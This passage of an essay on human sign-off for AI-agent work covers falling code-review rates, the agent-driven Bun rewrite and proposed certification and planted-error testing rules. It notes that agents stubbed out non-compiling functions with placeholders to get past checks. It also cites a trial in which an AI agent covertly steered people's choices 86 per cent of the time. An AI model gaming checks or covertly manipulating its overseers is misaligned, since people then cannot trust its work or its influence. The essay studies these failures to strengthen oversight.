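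A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, and the study's main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

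Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Human approval without comment | About 50 per cent | About 50 per cent |
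| An automated AI review | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |
| Merged | 91 per cent | 85 per cent |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so the figures don't prove that people approved code they hadn't read. But reviewers met the extra demand almost entirely with silent approvals, which take the least effort. Nothing in the study suggests that careless reviewers had less to lose in 2026 than in 2024, so the change probably came from the higher volume of pull requests and the arrival of AI reviewers.

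Some evidence also favoured the reviewers. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people were no less likely to review the AI-authored ones. They wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them and took about 20 per cent longer to finish.

He and colleagues checked for damage using the *revert rate*, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, and found that it fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which would have forced the company to undo many more changes.

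A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about the value of human review. Suppose that 10 per cent of changes contain a defect and human reviewers find half of the defects in the changes they review. If people review 89 per cent of changes, about 5.6 per cent of changes are merged with a defect. If they review 68 per cent, the figure is 6.6 per cent. That difference would disappear if agents introduced defects in 8.4 per cent of changes instead of 10. The revert rate could stay flat because people never found many defects, because AI reviewers found the ones people missed, or because the code improved as human review declined.

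Reverts also count only defects that somebody notices and decides to undo. He and colleagues point out that the measure misses outages, code that becomes harder to maintain, and defects that take longer to appear. Even a flat revert rate produces more reverts when the number of changes grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

A rule like the one reported at Amazon would have been demanding at this company, but perhaps possible. The company's 163 developers below senior level would have produced about 6,500 AI-authored pull requests a month if they wrote as many as the average developer. Its 181 senior, staff and principal engineers would each have had to review about 36 a month, while the median reviewer was commenting on three. At half an hour per review, that would have taken each engineer 18 hours, or roughly a tenth of a working month.

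Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The decline therefore seems to depend more on who submits the code, and how much they submit, than on whether an AI helped.

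*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing submitted about two thirds of them, and got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A careful project would scrutinise outsiders' changes more closely, because outsiders are less likely to notice what an agent has misunderstood.

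### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises his employer's product. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation added 1,009,272. About 64 agents worked at a time for 11 days, and the work cost around $165,000 at the public price. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

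Sumner could not have read it all in 11 days. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the original code would take 1,339 hours and the new code 2,523 hours, or 63 working weeks of 40 hours. At 1,000 lines an hour, the new code would still take 25 weeks. Even without sleeping, he would have had to read more than one line a second to finish in time. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute's output.

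Sumner relied on three other things, the first of which was his own direction of the agents. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, read over the resulting guide, and tried the method on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. He then watched the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When they replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He writes that the problem stopped within hours.

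His second safeguard was to have two reviewing agents check each piece of code before it was added. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to find what was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. But they were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

The third was Bun's existing test suite, which had more than 60,000 tests and made over a million checks on Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none had been skipped. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the original.

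He could therefore vouch for the method, the test results and the parts he had read, but he could not vouch for every line and did not claim to. When he merged the code, he was confident enough to commit to the translation, but not yet to release it. Over the following weeks, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and used software to feed random inputs to parts of the program around the clock. By mid-June, Anthropic's Claude Code was using the new version. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy.

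By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, about one for every 53,000 new lines, and had fixed them all, though others may have gone unnoticed. One fault was in the list Bun keeps of long file names. The agents had set the list's block size to a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048, which cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. A comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in until a later phase. The tests and the reviewing agents missed the fault, but a person who read that line would probably have asked whether the later phase had happened.

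Bun also suited this approach unusually well. The original program already showed the correct behaviour, and the tests could check most of it automatically. An agent that designs a new building has no earlier version to match. Bun's users could also install a fix within days, whereas the owner of a badly designed building may have to live with the mistake or pay to rebuild.

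## What a sign-off rule for agent work would have to require

Sumner could say what he had and had not checked in the new version of Bun, but a professional seal does not let the signer make that distinction. A rule that made signatures on agent-produced work trustworthy would have to require signers to state what they checked, and it would also have to give them a fair chance of finding errors.

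### A statement of what the signer checked

The simplest sign-off rule would require the signer to state briefly, beside the signature, what they examined, how they examined it, and what they took on trust. Audit reports and the Linux kernel's "Reviewed-by" lines already provide some of this information.

A signer's statement of what they checked takes minutes to write, but it could turn into boilerplate, with every signer claiming to have "reviewed the document using professional judgment". The statement is useful only if someone can check whether it is true. For example, if an accountant claims to have traced every income figure to a source document, a licensing board can compare that claim with the firm's records. A rule should also set a minimum scope of review for each type of work. Otherwise firms might compete by checking less, because clients can compare fees more easily than the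 scope of review.

### Time and freedom to refuse

A signer needs enough time to check the work, which the Wells Fargo employees never had. The signer also needs the power to hold the work back, as a QP or a notary can.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much time matters. An AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs and could look up only a limited number of figures. It caught none of the planted errors without lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was a language model and each error was a wrong figure, so people checking a design would not follow the same curve. Still, a deadline that allows only a third of the necessary checks could let about half of the errors through, and the signature would look the same.

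Formal authority is not enough either, because an AI agent can sway the person who holds it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

A firm can look for this problem by counting refusals. If an agent gets 5 per cent of its work wrong, a signer who catches 80 per cent of the errors should refuse about 4 items in 100. The chance that this signer refuses none of 200 items is about 0.03 per cent, so a signer with no refusals in that many items is probably not checking or not free to refuse. Signers could defeat this test by rejecting a few items for trivial reasons, and the count becomes less informative as the agent improves.

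Signers also need protection from their employers. US law forbids trucking companies from punishing drivers who refuse to drive when doing so would break safety rules, and a similar law could cover signers. It would sometimes protect a signer who was merely slow or obstructive. An employer could also get around it by giving the work to a more compliant signer. Keeping each refusal and its reasons attached to the document would make that harder, because the next signer would have to read the objection before signing.

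### Taking part early or redoing the key parts

A signer should set the requirements before the agent starts, because reviewers tend to miss omissions. Reviewers also tend to abandon their own correct answers once they see the machine's, so the signer should work out the key parts independently and save those answers before opening the agent's version.

Engineers in responsible charge already take part early, and auditors often make their own estimate of a figure before comparing it with the company's. Redoing only the key parts would take far less work than reproducing the whole output, which North Carolina's engineers must be able to do. The key parts are those that software can't check and that much of the other work depends on, such as the loads on a building.

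A signer could cheat by having the same agent redo the work, but the agent would probably repeat its mistakes. The rule should therefore require the signer to use a different method, and the software should record when the signer saved each answer.

### A limit on volume

A cap on how much one person may sign is meant to prevent cases like Cigna's 1.2-second denials. US federal laboratory rules already limit technicians who screen cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes a slide. Because employers could easily treat the limit as a quota, the rules also forbid laboratories from using it as a performance target.

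A cap on agent-produced work would have to reflect how long a proper check takes. If a tax return takes 40 minutes to check, an accountant with 400 hours can sign 600 of them, and a firm with 2,000 returns needs four such accountants. A firm might evade a cap on the number of signatures by bundling 50 documents under one signature, so a minimum time per document would work better. Signers could still leave a file open while doing something else, so the minimum would need occasional audits.

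At some volumes no reasonable cap would work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewing every flagged record at the same rate per person would take about 2,000 times as many reviewers. Pistillo's team, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that AI companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model. Other firms could do the same and require a signature only for decisions a person has time to make.

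### Random re-inspection

Most missed errors are never traced back to the person who signed for them. In the earlier example, inspectors had to re-examine about 31 per cent of items to make checking worthwhile for the signer. Identifying careless signers from their overall record takes much less re-examination.

Suppose an agent gets 5 per cent of returns wrong. A careful signer reduces that to 1 per cent, while a rubber-stamper leaves it at 5 per cent. An inspector re-examines 100 of each signer's 2,000 returns and investigates anyone with four or more wrong returns. If the inspector finds every error, this rule flags the rubber-stamper about 74 per cent of the time and the careful signer about 2 per cent of the time.

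Utah's prescription pilots include monthly checks of a sample at a similar rate. The inspector should not work for the signer's firm or be chosen by it, and the signer should not know in advance which items the inspector will pick. Re-inspection can't undo harm from work already released, so it suits tax returns, which can be amended, better than bridges.

### Testing signers with planted errors

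These conditions make errors easier to find, but they don't measure how many errors each signer finds. Airports measure this for baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and the system records the share of these images that each screener finds.

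Many countries require threat image projection. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take remedial training and pass an image test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). US clinical laboratories must similarly test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

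Planted errors may also improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched screens of 24 shapes for a rare T or O. Adding planted targets with immediate feedback raised the share of the other targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant change in false alarms. The paper also cites research finding that airports using threat image projection detected more threats than those without it, although the US keeps its performance data secret.

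The gains had limits. In another of Becker's experiments, with 160 students, planting only one kind of target did not improve detection of the other kind. Planting only wrong figures in tax returns might likewise not help a firm's signers notice a missing form. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier method that used bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also increased false alarms.

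*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they learned the result of every trial, probably because they were told so often that no target was present. It would therefore be safer to tell signers promptly about planted errors than to confirm every correct approval.

People can also learn to recognise the test. Riz à Porta's team had 51 airport screeners rate 600 test images, and estimated that 34 per cent of such images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport found 88 per cent of the planted threats, but they may find fewer real ones. Firms could reduce this problem by planting mistakes that the agent has made. The software must keep a clean copy of each document so that a planted mistake never reaches a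 client.

### Scoring the test

A signer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so a test must also include correct work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a standard measure of how well someone tells bad items from good ones:

d′ = z(share of bad items rejected) − z(share of good items rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A signer who rejects 80 per cent of bad items and 40 per cent of good ones scores 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Another who rejects 60 per cent and 5 per cent scores 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.89. The second catches fewer errors but is much better at telling good work from bad, and could catch more by becoming stricter.

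In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, a sensitivity score (d′) of about 1.13. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 per cent of cases with a planted error and 17 per cent of cases without one. A test of signers should therefore count an error as caught only if the signer refuses or corrects the work.

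Gan and Gan calculate that testing a reviewer on 100 bad and 100 good items would typically measure their score with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish the two signers above, but it is a lot of testing for one person. Pistillo's team has found no published test of this kind on the people who review agents' work at AI companies, although its own organisation has tested the automated monitors.

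### Qualified for one system, version and use

A signer's test score applies only to the kinds of errors in the test. In an August 2026 article in *Pharmaceutical Technology*, Drapeau proposes that drug companies qualify a reviewer for one AI system, at one version, for one use, against criteria set in advance. If any of these changed, the company would have to reassess the reviewer.

Drapeau would test the reviewer and the AI system together, much as drug companies test sterile manufacturing. Their staff run the whole process with a liquid that feeds microbes in place of the medicine, and the run can fail because of either the room or the people. In Drapeau's test, the reviewer would have to find specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Drapeau advises companies on workforce qualification, so he has a commercial interest in the idea,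 but it addresses a weakness of general AI training courses.

Testing could take more time than reviewing real work. Suppose a tax firm has five signers, two agents and four types of return, and each agent changes four times a year. Testing every combination after each change would mean 160 tests a year. At 200 returns per test and 12 minutes per return, that would take 6,400 hours, 16 times the 400 hours the firm spends reviewing real returns. Even with 20 returns per test, it would take 640 hours. Smaller firms would need professional bodies to supply shared test cases, and vendors to change their models less often. Firms might also try to avoid retests by defining a use as broadly as "tax work" or by calling every update minor.

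Signers may need retesting even if the agent doesn't change, because relying on it may weaken their own skills. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay in practice. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and every operator takes an operating test each year.

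A similar rule could have signers review some work with the agent's automated checks switched off. Otherwise, a CPA might score well only because TaxGPT's second agent had already flagged the suspicious entries.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act already contains some of these conditions. Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

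- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work. Article 14 does not set a maximum workload or a minimum detection rate, or require a signature. An agent that drafts tax returns or ordinary structural calculations would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

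Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera with a database. The user may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

If two reviewers each independently catch 60 per cent of false matches, together they miss only 16 per cent. But the same blurred photograph may mislead both, or each may assume that the other will look properly, as the lawyers in the Illinois case did. The reviewers therefore need to work separately, and a firm that let the second see the first's answer would lose much of the benefit.

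These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. Duties for most high-risk uses, including biometric identification, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law begin on 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

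### A certificate for a structural calculation

Suppose an agent drafts the calculation for 36 steel beams under an office floor. Each beam spans 8 metres and supports a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The floor weighs 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, and the agent allows another 2.5 for people and furniture. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.) With the usual European safety factors, each metre of beam must carry

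(1.35 × 3.5 + 1.5 × 2.5) × 3 ≈ 25.4 kilonewtons.

The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load tries to bend the beam, is then 25.4 × 8² ÷ 8 ≈ 203 kilonewton-metres. An ordinary seal on the calculation would show the engineer's name, licence number and signature, and the date. A scoped certificate could read as follows:

A certificate for a beam calculation drafted by an AI agent could record the following details. It names the agent and its version, and covers the bending and deflection of the 36 second-floor beams in calculation revision C, but not columns, foundations, beam connections or fire protection. The engineer set the loads and steel grade before the agent started, and approved the beam layout before the agent chose any beam sizes. The engineer also read every assumption and calculated the four most heavily loaded beams by hand before opening the agent's results, and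 a separate, conventional program recalculated all 36. The engineer relied on the architect's floor plan of 12 October 2026, which shows only offices; storage rooms would need much stronger beams. The engineer spent nine hours on the work. With this agent version and type of calculation, the engineer has rejected 14 of 20 planted errors and 1 of 40 correct calculations. The certificate lapses if the loads, layout or calculation change.

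Suppose the client plans to keep an archive in one part of the floor. Storage loads can reach 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre, which would raise the bending moment in the beams below to about 383 kilonewton-metres, 88 per cent more. Neither the hand calculations nor the separate program would reveal the problem, because both start from the same floor plan. With the certificate, the client can see the assumption at once and correct it before anyone orders the steel, rather than having to find it among the pages of the sealed calculation.

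The certificate also lets the client estimate how much the signature raises the chance that a calculation is correct. The engineer approved 39 of 40 correct calculations and 6 of 20 wrong ones, so by the formula for signed work the signature multiplies the odds that a calculation is correct by 0.975 ÷ 0.3 = 3.25. If the agent gets 95 per cent of such calculations right, about 98.4 per cent of those the engineer signs are correct. This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors in the test, the engineer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, and real errors may be harder to find.

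If a beam later failed, a licensing board could compare each entry in the certificate with the engineer's saved files. With only a seal, the board would first have to establish what the engineer had done. But the certificate should not reduce the engineer's legal responsibility, or firms would list every difficult question as not covered. A board could prevent this by requiring the certificate to name who is responsible for each excluded part.

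Engineers may also resist publishing their test records, and a firm that had to publish them would be tempted to plant easy errors. An outside body would need to choose the errors and keep the scores.
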